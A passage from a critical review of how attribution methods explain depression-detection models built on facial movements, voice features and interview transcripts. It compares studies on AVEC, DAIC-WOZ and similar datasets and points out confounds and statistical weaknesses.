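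A heat map drawn directly on the face avoids the second model, but the viewer must work out which cue it marks. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows this difficulty with a network that estimates age. For three people of different ages, the map highlights the same region around the eyes. Further analysis suggests that the network used large irises and round eyes for the child, more visible white of the eye and clearer eyebrows for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles for the oldest person. In a depression classifier, a bright patch over the eyes could likewise mean a lowered gaze, drooping eyelids, the absence of a smile, the person's age or a pair of glasses.

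Concept relevance propagation, developed by Achtibat and colleagues, extends LRP by following the relevance that passes through one internal channel of the network at a time. It then displays the example images in which that channel mattered most. If these all contained lowered eyelids, a researcher would have some reason to name the channel after them. The name would still be a human judgement, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge of their own labels. For a cue that exists only over time, the examples would have to be clips, in which many things change at once.

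## What attribution studies report about the face

Attribution studies of the face differ in what they give the model. Some give it images, so the method attributes the prediction to pixels, and a researcher must then identify the cue those pixels show. Others give it OpenFace measurements, so the method attributes the prediction to named quantities, such as AU12 intensity or gaze angle.

### Heat maps of still faces

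*Visually Interpretable Representation Learning for Depression Recognition from Facial Images* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2020) introduced DepressNet, which estimates a BDI-II score from one video frame at a time. *Deep Learning for Depression Recognition with Audiovisual Cues* (He, Niu and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was built. The network was first trained to recognise faces, using 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. Zhou and colleagues then replaced its last layer with one that outputs a severity score and trained it further on the AVEC 2013 and 2014 recordings. Because the network averages its feature maps just before the output, they could apply class activation mapping to it.

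The maps marked the eye region as the most indicative of severity, but Moreno and colleagues object that the maps leave unclear how the face moves. A still frame, for example, cannot show reduced movement. Song and colleagues similarly point out that people with and without depression can show the same neutral face.

*Facial Expression Analysis Using Decomposed Multiscale Spatiotemporal Networks* (2022) moved from frames to video and applied Grad-CAM to several networks trained on AVEC 2014. The maps centred on the eyes and mouth. The paper attributes its best network's accuracy to how well it captures changes of expression in those regions, but the published maps show only one example face and cannot establish that attention to those regions caused the lower error.

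### Expresso-AI

Moreno and colleagues went further in Expresso-AI by trying to convert pixel attributions into action units. One version of the paper is dated 2026, but Moreno described the framework in an MIT thesis in February 2021 and presented the paper with colleagues at a conference in September 2023.

The researchers took video networks trained to recognise human actions and trained them further to predict BDI-II scores from the 300 recordings of AVEC 2014. They count 150 participants, but according to the organisers' figures there were only 83 or 84. They kept the organisers' test set. A face detector cropped the tightest square around each face without straightening it, so a tilted head stayed tilted. The network scored short clips, and a recording's predicted severity was the average of its clips' scores.

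The best of eight networks had a mean absolute error of 6.63 points on the 63-point scale. That is a large error for an analysis that compares severity levels, since the "mild" band runs only from 14 to 19. Moreno and colleagues report an improvement on DepressNet, but their network improved only the root mean square error, which gives more weight to large errors (8.54 against 8.88). DepressNet's mean absolute error was slightly lower, at 6.60. More recent models are clearly more accurate. Liao, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Depression Assessment from Face Videos by Weakly Supervised Learning*, reached a mean absolute error of 5.11 and a root mean square error of 6.89 on the same dataset.

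Moreno and colleagues then computed DeepLIFT attributions for the test clips and examined them in three ways.

In Moreno and colleagues' heat maps, the forehead was brighter for people with moderate and severe depression than for those with minimal depression, which the researchers linked to frowning. The mouth was brighter in the minimal group. The maps show absolute values, so a bright mouth may have raised or lowered the predicted score. Headsets and microphones were also bright. The researchers suspect that people wearing them in the training data more often had high depression scores, which would make the equipment a shortcut for the model, but they don't report headset counts by severity to confirm this.

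The second analysis added up the attributions inside each part of the face, using landmarks to find the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and jaw. This pooling gives up conservation, and a headset beside the face drops out of the comparison, while a microphone in front of the mouth might count as mouth. Three patterns emerged:

- Mouth totals were high for people whom the network correctly placed in the moderate or severe range, and low for those whose severity it underestimated.
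- Nose totals were low for people correctly placed in the minimal or mild range, and high for those whose severity it overestimated.
- Eye totals rose with moderate and severe depression and fell with mild and minimal depression.

Moreno and colleagues explain these patterns by behaviour, such as nose wrinkling or averted gaze, but arithmetic could produce much the same result. If the network predicts 40 for one person and 10 for another, conservation means that the first person's attributions total 30 points more over a whole clip. Any region that receives a steady share of that total will rise with the prediction. In all three patterns, the regional total is high where the predicted score is high. Dividing each regional total by the clip's total would remove this effect, but Moreno and colleagues do not describe doing this.

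The third analysis avoids that problem by correlating each frame's total attribution with the presence of action units within clips. Among the clips the network scored correctly, AU9 (nose wrinkling) had the strongest link with attributions in the severe group, while AU4 (brow lowering) stood out in the moderate group. The most negative correlations were for AU6 and AU12, the raised cheeks and lip corners of a genuine smile, so frames with a smile tended to lower the predicted severity.

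The smile result is the most believable of these because it fits clinical observation and, as the next studies show, results from a model trained on other people. But Moreno and colleagues ran no significance tests and present their findings as hypotheses. Their analysis would also miss stillness as a cue, because if a network gave someone a high score for hardly moving their face, no action unit would vary with the attributions.

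### Models that start from measured movements

*Explainable Depression Detection Based on Facial Expression Using LSTM* (Mahayossanunt, Nupairoj and colleagues, 2023) uses 474 recordings of Thai clinical interviews. It takes its labels from a seven-question version of the Hamilton scale and counts moderate and severe cases as depressed. OpenFace converted each video into 40 measurements per frame: 17 action-unit intensities, 18 yes/no values for action-unit presence, three angles of head rotation and two of gaze. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, read these in one-second blocks. The best-performing network classified 44 of 48 people correctly, missing three of the 13 with depression. Changing one training setting, which controls how certain the labels are assumed to be, reduced the number classified correctly to as few as 38. The paper's explanation covers only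 the best-performing network.

Integrated gradients estimated how far, on average, each measurement moved the prediction towards or away from "depressed". Jaw dropping (AU26), lip stretching (AU20), tightened eyelids (AU7), turning the head and both gaze angles moved it towards "depressed", while smiling (AU6 and AU12), nodding and tilting the head moved it away. Mahayossanunt and colleagues conclude that depressed patients look in no specific direction and move their eyes more slowly. The attributions do not support so much detail, since the average effect of a gaze angle does not measure how fast the eyes move.

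Attributions for single cues can be fragile, as the results for AU25, the parting of the lips, show. Its intensity pushed the prediction towards "not depressed", while its presence pushed it towards "depressed". Mahayossanunt and colleagues suggest that talking can indicate either, depending on what a person says, but the network received no speech. A simpler explanation is that the two measurements describe nearly the same movement, and the network gave them weights that partly cancel. Adding the two attributions would be safer than interpreting either alone.

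The study also ranks its groups of measurements. Action-unit presence (18 measurements) comes first, followed by action-unit intensity (17), head pose (three) and gaze (two). The ranking matches the order of group size, so if the group values are totals, gaze may have come last only because it had the fewest measurements.

Jin, Ye and Li (2025), in *Diagnosis of depression based on facial multimodal data*, used E-DAIC, which supplies OpenFace measurements instead of video to protect participants' privacy. Their model combines a visual network with an audio network and predicted PHQ-8 scores with a mean absolute error of 3.51 points. Averaged over blocks of 100 frames, action units contributed most to its predictions, followed by head pose and audio, with gaze last. Eight action units stood out:

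| Action unit | Movement |
|---|---|
| AU04 | Brows lowered |
| AU05 | Upper eyelids raised |
| AU14 | Lip corners tightened |
| AU15 | Lip corners pulled down |
| AU17 | Chin raised |
| AU23 | Lips tightened |
| AU26 | Jaw dropped |
| AU45 | Blink |

Jin and colleagues do not name the attribution method or its baseline, which makes the ranking hard to interpret. It is also unclear whom they tested. They list 163 people for training, 56 for validation and 10 for testing, which adds up to 229, but they give a total of 219. The standard E-DAIC test set has 56 people rather than 10.

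*Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* reaches the opposite result about gaze. It trained classifiers on E-DAIC and tested them on recordings from a German clinical trial, then did the reverse. Gaze ranked first by SHAP value in both directions, and it dominated more strongly when the training data were E-DAIC, the dataset in which Jin and colleagues ranked gaze last. The inputs probably explain much of the difference. Jin and colleagues' model received measurements over time, whereas the transfer study summarised each recording in statistics such as the range and irregularity of gaze. If depressed people look around less, the range of gaze captures this in one number, while a model given only the angle at each moment must learn to derive it. The SHAP values also came from a separate model made of decision trees, trained to provide explanations, so they may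 not describe the classifiers that transferred best.

Xu, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *A dual-stream temporal attention LSTM with visual feature enhancement for depression screening*, filmed 76 incarcerated people in eastern China and used psychiatrists' diagnoses as labels. One stream of their model processes the images, and the other processes 20 action units and estimates of emotion. SHAP ranked AU4 and AU15 as the most influential features. Removing the action-unit stream lowered the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random depressed case above a random non-depressed one) by only 2.6% from 0.934. The image stream therefore performed nearly as well alone, and a ranking of action units cannot show which cues it used.

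### Where the findings agree and conflict

| Study | Data | Model input | Attribution method | Leading regions or cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | AVEC 2013 and 2014 | Single frames | Activation maps | Eyes |
| *Facial Expression Analysis Using Decomposed Multiscale Spatiotemporal Networks* | AVEC 2014 | Video | Grad-CAM | Eyes, mouth |
| Moreno and colleagues | AVEC 2014 | Video | DeepLIFT | Towards depression: AU4, AU9. Away: AU6, AU12. Also headsets |
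| Mahayossanunt and colleagues | Thai interviews | OpenFace measurements over time | Integrated gradients | Towards depression: AU7, AU20, AU26, head turning, gaze. Away: AU6, AU12, AU14, nodding |
| Jin and colleagues | E-DAIC | OpenFace measurements over time, and audio | Not named | AU4, AU5, AU14, AU15, AU17, AU23, AU26, AU45; gaze least |
| *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* | E-DAIC and a German trial | Statistics for each recording | SHAP | Gaze first, then AU15 (trained on the German data) or AU7 (trained on E-DAIC) |
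| Xu and colleagues | Incarcerated people in China | Video and action units | SHAP | AU4, AU15 |

The pixel studies all highlight the eyes, and Liao and colleagues cite three more face-video models whose maps highlighted the eyes along with the cheeks, eyebrows or mouth. This agreement is weaker support than the number of studies suggests. According to Liao and colleagues, AVEC 2013 and 2014 are the only public datasets that combine raw facial video with rigorous depression labels, so researchers who need pixels repeatedly use the same small group of German speakers. The eyes are also informative for tasks unrelated to depression, such as the age estimation that Achtibat and colleagues examined.

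Smiles are the best-supported cue. AU6 and AU12, the facial action units involved in smiling, lowered the depression predictions of both the network from Moreno and colleagues and the one from Mahayossanunt and colleagues, even though the two studies differed in country, labels, inputs and attribution method.

AU4 and AU15 also recur, but some overlap is likely by chance. Jin and colleagues' list contains eight of the 18 action units that OpenFace detects. If another study picked two of the 18 at random, both would be on the list 18% of the time. A high rank also may not show the direction of an effect. In two early studies from Song and colleagues' survey, severely depressed people pulled their lip corners down (AU15) less, and the transfer study's AU15 feature measures how irregular the movement was. A high rank for AU15 could therefore mean that either a downturned mouth or a still one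 raised the score.

Findings also conflict for other action units. Moreno and colleagues found that AU9 was the strongest sign of severe depression, but its presence pushed Mahayossanunt and colleagues' model towards "not depressed". AU23 and AU45 also pushed that model towards "not depressed", but Jin and colleagues list both as cues for depression.

The findings on AU14 are the most puzzling. *Context Matters* (2026) cites an early study of clinical interviews in which hand-coded AU14 alone detected depression with 88% accuracy. AU14 is also on Jin and colleagues' list, but Mahayossanunt and colleagues found that it counted against depression and grouped it with smiling and talking. In *Multimodal AI for predicting comorbid REM sleep behavior disorder* (2026), AU14 was among the leading features for separating 19 depressed people who had a sleep disorder from 12 who did not. Since all 31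 were depressed, AU14 must have reflected some difference other than whether they had depression.

These conflicts do not show which study is wrong. A person reading a fable aloud moves the mouth differently from one answering questions about sleep, and the meaning of head posture also changes between datasets. Ahmad, Goecke and Ireland (2021), in *CNN Depression Severity Level Estimation from Upper Body vs. Face-Only Images*, found that adding the upper body to the image changed performance only slightly, whereas results varied between datasets. The attribution methods also measure different things, and the baseline differs from study to study. Mahayossanunt and colleagues used a series of zeros as their baseline and also padded interviews shorter than 11 minutes with zeros, so the baseline may resemble the empty end of a recording more than a neutral face. A clean comparison would apply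 one method and one baseline to several models trained on the same people.

### Expression, age, glasses or identity

Even perfect agreement on the eye region would not show whether the model detected an expression there or something else, such as age, glasses, a shadow from the ceiling light or the shape of one person's eyes. This ambiguity matters most if one of these correlates with the depression label, as Moreno and colleagues suspect the headsets do. A headset is easy to spot in a heat map. But if the depressed participants in a dataset were older and the network relied on wrinkles, the heat map would highlight the area around the eyes, and a clinician might interpret this as a tired expression.

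Highlighting moments instead of regions leaves the same ambiguity. Liao and colleagues' model scores stretches of video by their relevance to its prediction, and they acknowledge that the highlighted behaviours reflect the model's confidence, not expert-validated clinical markers. In *Salient moment detection for depression prediction*, Papadopoulou (2025) asked 17 lay viewers to describe the cues in moments that a face-and-voice model had singled out. Their answers can suggest what the model detected, but Papadopoulou notes that the method does not show which feature was responsible, or even whether it came from the face or the voice.

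Measuring facial movement removes wrinkles and glasses from the input, provided they don't affect the measuring software, but the movements can still identify the speaker. *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features* (2025) reduced videos of 1,429 speakers to expression and jaw movements, leaving out the estimated shape of the face. A network still identified the right speaker 61% of the time. People evidently move their faces in distinctive ways, which a depression classifier could learn instead of signs of illness.

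In AVEC 2014, the same person can appear in both training and test recordings. A network that recognised a returning participant could predict something close to that person's earlier score, and its attributions would still fall on the eyes and mouth. Xu and colleagues prevented this by keeping all of each person's clips in the same subset of the data. However, their final test set had only eight people, so the depressed and non-depressed participants could easily have differed by chance in age or in whether they wore glasses.

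## What attribution studies report about the voice and words

As with the face, some researchers train a small model on named measurements, such as pause length or the share of negative words. Others give a deep network the audio or text itself and then look for the parts that influenced its predictions. Attributions from a small model refer to named measurements, but they explain only that model. A deep network trained on the same interviews may rely on something nobody measured.

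### Eighty-two measurements in four datasets

In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) represented each speaker with 82 numbers. Most describe the voice, the vocabulary or the structure of sentences. Two of them, jitter and shimmer, measure how much successive vocal-fold vibrations differ in timing and strength. The researchers trained XGBoost, a model made of many small decision trees, and examined it with SHAP and LIME.

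They repeated the analysis on DAIC-WOZ, ANDROIDS, EATD (162 Chinese speakers with self-report labels) and a private dataset of about 200 people from an online mental health service. For three of these datasets, they also quote the F1 score of a recurrent network from earlier work.

| Dataset | AUC | F1 | F1 of the recurrent network | Pauses in depressed speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.64 | More |
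| ANDROIDS | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.83 | More |
| EATD | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.71 | Fewer |
| Private set | 0.63 | Not given | Not given | Fewer |

The recurrent networks did better each time. The studies may have divided the data differently, which could explain the gap, but the networks may also have used information outside the 82 features, which SHAP values for the decision trees cannot identify.

No feature was among the most influential in all four datasets. Reduced variation in pitch was among them in DAIC-WOZ and EATD, and low intensity, jitter and shimmer were in DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS. Emotional tone mattered in every dataset except DAIC-WOZ. Lyberatos and colleagues plot the SHAP values without listing them, so the only exact figures for individual features are the averages for depressed and non-depressed speakers.

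Those averages cast doubt on the pause result. In ANDROIDS, pauses take up 0.035% of the average control's recording and 0.12% of the average patient's, or about 0.02 and 0.09 seconds in total for recordings of average length (55 and 72 seconds). Anyone who talks for a minute pauses for much longer than that. The software was probably detecting something else, perhaps brief dropouts in the sound, so the label "pauses" in the SHAP ranking would mislead a clinician.

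Chance could also explain why the direction of the differences changes between datasets. Among 82 features, about four should differ between the groups by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold. Three differed in DAIC-WOZ and five in EATD, and none of the five remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The only difference that remained significant in the private set was a higher share of negative words among depressed people.

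ANDROIDS gave the firmest results. After correction, patients still differed from controls in sadness of voice, negative sentiment, intensity and coherence (how similar in meaning nearby sentences are). But three of these four are hard to interpret:

- The text of the paper reports lower coherence in patients, while its table gives them the higher value, 0.31 against 0.21.
- The researchers equalised the amplitude of every recording before measuring intensity, so a low value may reflect an uneven voice more than a quiet one.
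- The sadness score comes from a second deep network, which other researchers had trained to recognise emotions in recordings of English-speaking actors. Attributing a prediction to "sadness" passes the question on to that network, which may be responding to slowness, low pitch or something particular to Italian.

A separate test trained the model on one group of features at a time. The group covering pitch, intensity and timing did best on average across all the datasets and conditions, which included stress, anxiety and attention problems, and voice quality did worst. Yet jitter and shimmer, which are voice-quality features, ranked near the top by SHAP in DAIC-WOZ and ANDROIDS. Both results can be true because a feature that predicts little by itself may help a model that already has the others. Shimmer was also the most prominent feature for anxiety and stress, so it is at best a sign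 of general distress.

### When LIME and SHAP choose different features

In *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection*, Estevez, Ortega and Miguel (2026) used attribution to select features. They combined the DAIC-WOZ interviews with the later ones from E-DAIC, measured features of the participants' speech, and used LIME and SHAP separately to select the 15 most important features in the training data. They then trained new models on each set of 15 and tested them on people whose data had not been used for selection or training.

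A small neural network classified 82% of the test group correctly using the features LIME chose and 67% using SHAP's. Fifteen features picked at random also gave 67%. The test group had 54 people, so LIME's lead is about eight people. LIME's result was also the best of 15 combinations of model and feature set that the researchers compared on that group, so some of the lead is likely to be luck. Even so, the two methods chose feature sets that differed greatly in usefulness, which is a reason not to treat either ranking as the definitive list of vocal signs of depression.

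LIME ranked the delay before answering first, which fits the clinical observation that depressed people respond slowly. Most of the other features are harder to interpret. Nine of the 15 are cepstral coefficients, numbers that summarise the overall shape of the sound spectrum, or their rates of change. Software can compute these exactly, but a listener could not tell that a patient's sixth coefficient was unusual, so a measured feature can be nearly as hard to describe in words as one that a network learned. Four of the nine average a coefficient's acceleration over time. This average depends mostly on how fast the coefficient is changing at the start and end of each stretch of speech, so these four may partly reflect where the software cut the recording. Estevez and colleagues suggest altered articulation as an explanation, which is possible.

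Three features on the list concern pitch. Their values did not fit the familiar description of depressed speech as monotonous, and Estevez and colleagues interpret them as a change in how pitch moves instead of a uniform flattening. Lyberatos and colleagues had earlier found reduced pitch variability in many of the same interviews, but the two studies measured it differently. One feature in the Lyberatos study is the highest pitch minus the lowest, which a single tracking error can inflate, while Estevez and colleagues used the spread of the middle values within each turn. Whether the same people show "flat pitch" can evidently depend on the formula used.

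### Entropy and the order of events

Averages discard how a voice changes during an interview. Samanta (2026), in *Entropy-Dominated Temporal Vocal Dynamics as Digital Biomarkers for Depression Detection*, tested whether this loses useful information. The study covers 142 DAIC-WOZ participants, 42 of them depressed. It represents each person as a sequence of 150 utterances with 150 acoustic values per utterance, and calculates the Shannon entropy of each value over the interview:

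H = −Σ p_b log p_b

Samanta computed entropy by sorting a feature's values into bins and finding the share of values, p_b, in each bin b. Entropy is high when the values spread evenly over many bins and low when most fall into one. Shuffling the utterances would leave it unchanged, so it measures how varied a voice was but not how the voice changed over time.

A logistic regression using these entropies reached a cross-validated AUC of 0.646, compared with 0.593 when it used each feature's mean, standard deviation and maximum instead. The entropy result fell to 0.615 under a stricter procedure that chose the model's settings separately within each round of training. At the chosen threshold, the model identified 17 of the 42 depressed participants and wrongly classified 18 of the 100 others as depressed.

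Samanta then shuffled the labels 1,000 times and retested the model each time. The shuffled AUCs averaged 0.496 with a standard deviation of 0.072, and the real AUC was higher than almost all of them (p = 0.017). This test compares entropy only with chance, although the paper's abstract presents the result as a significant improvement over the averages. Entropy differs from the averages by 0.053, or 0.022 with the stricter figure, and Samanta does not test whether either difference could be due to chance.

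Short interviews pose a further problem because Samanta pads any with fewer than 150 utterances with zeros. If a feature's values are spread evenly over ten bins, its entropy is 2.30. If the person spoke only 75 utterances, the 75 added zeros all fall into one bin. That bin's share rises to 55%, the others fall to 5% each, and the entropy drops to 1.68, even though the voice was just as varied. Entropy may therefore partly reflect how many times a person spoke. The most stable features also have no clinical names yet. One ranked in the top ten in all five rounds of cross-validation, but the paper identifies it only by a channel number. Samanta advises matching such channels to known acoustic measures before interpreting them clinically.

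### Why pretrained speech encoders are harder to read

Large speech encoders such as WavLM learn from tens of thousands of hours of recordings by predicting hidden stretches of sound. Doing this well requires information about the next word, the speaker and changes in pitch. The training doesn't force the encoder to represent these separately, so an attribution to one of its 1,024 numbers can't be usefully labelled as a feature of speech the way an attribution to pause length can.

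Researchers often study whole layers. In a technique called probing, they train a simple classifier on the output of one layer and measure how well it predicts depression. If the layer that does best is known to carry intonation, then intonation is a plausible cue. *Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (2026) cites earlier studies for the view that middle layers often carry intonation and emotion best. Li, Chng and Guan (2025), in *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Depression Detection from Speech*, instead assume that early layers carry sound and late layers carry meaning.

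Results on depression data do not establish whether intonation or meaning matters more. Li and colleagues tested the layers of WavLM-Large on DAIC-WOZ and obtained macro-F1 scores from 0.38 to 0.70. Layers 6 and 20 of the 24 did well, while layers 2, 8 and 18 did badly. Neighbouring layers hold similar information, so a real preference for intonation or meaning should produce a smooth rise and fall. The jagged pattern looks more like noise from the development set, which has only 35 people. Such scores can be unstable, as the complete model reached 0.81 when the researchers chose the training checkpoint that scored best on those same 35 people, but 0.576 under cross-validation on the whole dataset.

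*Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* used a smaller, 12-layer version of WavLM and found the best F1, 0.561, at layer 8. Earlier single-language work had favoured layer 6. Neither position closely matches the two peaks in the larger network.

In *Why Pre-trained Models Fail*, Zhang, Ahmed and Epps (2025) tried to separate how a person speaks from what they say. For each sentence, they trained a new vector to resemble the speech encoder's output but differ from a representation of the sentence's text. The new vector should therefore capture the speaker's delivery without the words. On the DAIC-WOZ development set, a simple classifier using one WavLM layer averaged an F1 of 0.647, and the separated version reached 0.755. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these encoders underperform because they mix words with sound.

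Their table supports a weaker conclusion. The separated version scored 0.755 with a list of 300 numbers, but with 100, 200, 400 or 500 it scored between 0.552 and 0.634, below the single layer every time. With wav2vec 2.0, another encoder, only one of the five sizes beat the single layer. Much of the gain could come from choosing the best size based on results from only 35 people.

Even completely separating the voice from the words would not show which cue a classifier uses. Removing the text leaves pitch, pauses, the speaker's identity and the sound of the microphone, any of which might predict the label in a small dataset. Probing has a similar limit because it can show that a layer contains information about depression or intonation, but not that a classifier built on that layer uses it.

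### Maps of vowels, sentences and words

A few studies have tried to explain deep networks in terms a listener would recognise. In *Toward Knowledge-Driven Speech-Based Models of Depression*, Feng (2022) trained a network to label quarter-second pieces of speech as one of five vowels or "not a vowel". A second network predicted depression from the six category scores over time. Feng then replaced the scores for randomly chosen categories with random values and used a version of LIME to estimate how much each category affected the predictions for the 35 people in the DAIC-WOZ development set.

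The "not a vowel" category ranked fifth or sixth out of six in importance for 19 of the 35 people. It includes consonants and any silence within an utterance, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that pauses are a leading cue. Feng names /a/ as the most important vowel, but /u/ ranked first for 12 people and /a/ for nine. The /u/ label is also unreliable, because only about a quarter of the pieces that the first network classified as /u/ were actually /u/. Importance attributed to the /u/ score could therefore belong to several other sounds.

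Deng, Luz and de la Fuente Garcia (2023), in *Hierarchical Attention Interpretation*, explained predictions at two levels, first for the whole recording and then for single sentences. Their network processed the sound and transcript of each sentence in a D-Vlog video and combined the sentences into one prediction. To trace that prediction back to the input, they multiplied each layer's attention weights by the gradient of the depression score, discarded negative values and followed the result through all the layers. They used this to rank the sentences and, within the top ones, to map the relevance of the words and the parts of the spectrogram.

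Deng and colleagues show the result for one correctly classified speaker, picked at random from the test set. The top sentences mention depression outright, including the phrase "depression has been kicking in". The highlighted words are "depression", "taking", "over", "I", "myself" and "bad". In the spectrogram, the highlights fall on the loud harmonics of voiced speech. Deng and colleagues suspect that linking the sound to the text drew the network towards articulated speech. They leave open whether a network given only sound would highlight pauses.

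This single example shows that the method can pick out a sentence about depression, and it suggests that the network responds to talk about symptoms, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Based on the published scores, the network correctly identified about 35 depressed speakers. If only two of them had explanations like this one, a random pick would still land on one of the two about 6% of the time, so the example cannot rule out at the usual 5% level that the pattern is that rare. Random selection avoids favoring the most attractive map, but the choice was limited to correct predictions. The scores also point to about six false alarms, whose maps would have been more revealing because they might show whether the network flags anyone who mentions depression.

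*AttentionDep* (Ibrahimov, Anwar and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name that classifies Reddit posts into four levels of depression severity. The model assigns attention weights first to single words and then to pairs of neighbouring words. A network of mental health facts, which the researchers extracted mainly from Wikipedia, guides the weights for the pairs. On a set of 5,080 posts, the model's F1, adapted to ordered categories, was 0.741 with single words alone, 0.760 with pairs added, and 0.795 with the mental health facts as well.

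Word pairs make the explanations easier to read. In a post labeled "moderate", "abusive" and "relationship" each received a medium weight, while "abusive relationship" received a high one. In a "severe" post, the pair "diagnosed anxiety" stood out. The model also gave weight to "stereotype" and "disgustingly" in posts with little sign of depression. Attention weights have no sign, so they don't show whether those words raised or lowered the predicted severity.

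Ibrahimov and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether attention measures importance. Their design is also open to an objection that Deng and colleagues raised against an earlier model. A recurrent network combines each word with information from the words on both sides before AttentionDep weighs it, so a high weight on "relationship" may reflect something elsewhere in the sentence. Like Deng and colleagues, they present only selected examples, one or a few for each level of severity, and don't count which words ranked highest across the whole dataset.

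### How far the cues match the clinical description

*An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* (2026) uses an audio language model to describe each voice in named concepts, then classifies the speaker from those descriptions. For correctly classified speakers, SHAP ranked reduced pitch variability and slow tempo highest, but some people without depression also had both.

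| Study | Data | What the attribution explains | Leading cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyberatos and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ | Decision trees on 82 features | Pauses, less pitch variation, low intensity, jitter and shimmer |
| Lyberatos and colleagues | ANDROIDS | Decision trees on 82 features | Emotional tone, jitter and shimmer, intensity, coherence |
| Lyberatos and colleagues | EATD | Decision trees on 82 features | Less variation in pitch and rhythm, slow articulation, sad tone |
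| Lyberatos and colleagues | Private set | Decision trees on 82 features | Emotional tone, balance of content and function words |
| Estevez and colleagues | DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC | Small neural network on 15 features | Delay before answering, cepstral coefficients, pitch movement |
| Samanta | DAIC-WOZ | Logistic regression on entropies | Variability of unnamed acoustic channels |
| *An Audio Language Model-Based Voice Concept Bottleneck Framework for Interpretable Health Assessment* | Speech recordings | Classifier on named voice concepts | Less pitch variation, slow tempo |
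| Feng | DAIC-WOZ | Recurrent network on vowel scores | /u/ and /a/; non-vowels least |
| Deng and colleagues | D-Vlog, one speaker | Deep network on sound and text | "Depression", "I", "myself", "bad"; voiced sound |
| Ibrahimov and colleagues | Reddit, example posts | Deep network on text | "Abusive relationship", "diagnosed anxiety" |

Slowness is the best-supported vocal cue. Three studies that measured it in different ways found a delay before answering, slow articulation or slow tempo, which agrees with descriptions of depression going back to Kraepelin. Two of the studies found flat pitch, but Estevez and colleagues' data count against the simple version of that finding. Only Lyberatos and colleagues report quietness, and the doubt about equalised recordings applies to their result. None of the rankings includes low average pitch, the remaining item in Kraepelin's description. In EATD,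 the depressed speakers' average pitch was slightly higher, though this was before correction for multiple tests.

This agreement comes almost entirely from models whose inputs researchers chose because clinicians had already described them. Explanations of such a model can only attribute its predictions to those inputs, such as speech rate and pitch range. The deep networks could use a wider range of cues, and their explanations resemble the clinical description much less.

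The vocal cues also reflect few of the symptoms of depression. *Towards Interpretable Depression Detection* (2026) links acoustic measures to the nine symptoms in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. Pause length, speech rate, articulation rate and pitch variability are all linked to the same symptom, psychomotor retardation, a visible slowing of movement and speech. Only one of the eight PHQ-8 questions covers that symptom, so a classifier that relied on slowness could predict the rest of the score only because slowed people tend to have other symptoms too.

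Negative wording is the only clinical sign in language with support from more than one speaker, in ANDROIDS and in the private set. The best-known sign, frequent use of "I" and "me", appears only in Deng and colleagues' single case. Lyberatos and colleagues could not have found it, because their pronoun feature counts "they" and "it" along with "I". The other highlighted phrases name an illness, a diagnosis or a painful relationship. They describe what has happened to the person, which a clinician would learn from reading the post.

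## Experiments that separate the patient's words from the interview script

Interviewers choose the subjects that participants discuss, whereas people who write online posts or record vlogs choose their own. When participants in DAIC-WOZ talk about therapy, it is mostly because Ellie, the interviewer, asked about it, and she asks some questions only after certain answers. A classifier that reads the whole transcript can therefore learn from her questions as well as the participants' answers, and a list of influential words does not show who said them. To test for this more directly, researchers have trained models on one side of the conversation and compared a model's scores for the same person on different subjects.

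### One side of the conversation at a time

In *DAIC-WOZ*, a paper named after the dataset, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024) trained each of two models twice, once on only the participants' words and once on only Ellie's. Ellie's words vary little because her hidden operator chose from 191 fixed prompts, including general questions, requests to say more, and short reactions such as "that's great" and "i'm sorry". Across the 107 training interviews, Ellie used 232 different words and the participants used 5,858.

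One of the models was a Longformer, a language model designed for long documents. The other was a graph network, which uses the words in each interview but ignores their order. Burdisso and colleagues evaluated both on the 35 people in the development set, 12 of whom counted as depressed. The published scores are macro-F1, and the numbers of people in brackets are inferred from them.

| Text given to the model | Longformer | Graph network |
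|---|---|---|
| Participant's words only | 0.72 (26 of 35 correct) | 0.85 (30 correct) |
| Ellie's words only | 0.84 (30 correct) | 0.88 (31 correct) |
| "Depressed" only if both versions agree | 0.79 (29 correct) | 0.90 (32 correct) |

The Longformer classified four more people correctly from Ellie's words than from the participants' words, and the graph network classified one more. This is weak evidence that the questions are more informative than the answers. More importantly, a model given nothing the participant said classified 31 of 35 people correctly, while labelling everyone "not depressed" would get 23 right.

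Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited Ellie's prompts to show how well a model could score by using this shortcut. Their score of 0.90 was the highest any text-only model had reached on this dataset. Requiring agreement did not help the Longformer, because it then found only seven of the 12 depressed people, compared with ten from Ellie's words alone.

All of these scores are probably too high, because the researchers' software tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and kept the one that scored best on the same 35 people used to calculate the reported scores. The patient and interviewer models both had this advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone.

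### What the Ellie-only models learned

The graph network made the shortcut visible because it gives every word a probability of depression, just as it gives one to every interview. Its nodes are the interviews and the words in them. Links connect each interview to its words, with more weight for words that few other interviews contain. They also connect words that occur together more often than chance would predict. The calculation has two steps:

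H = σ(ÃW₀)

Z = softmax(ÃHW₁)

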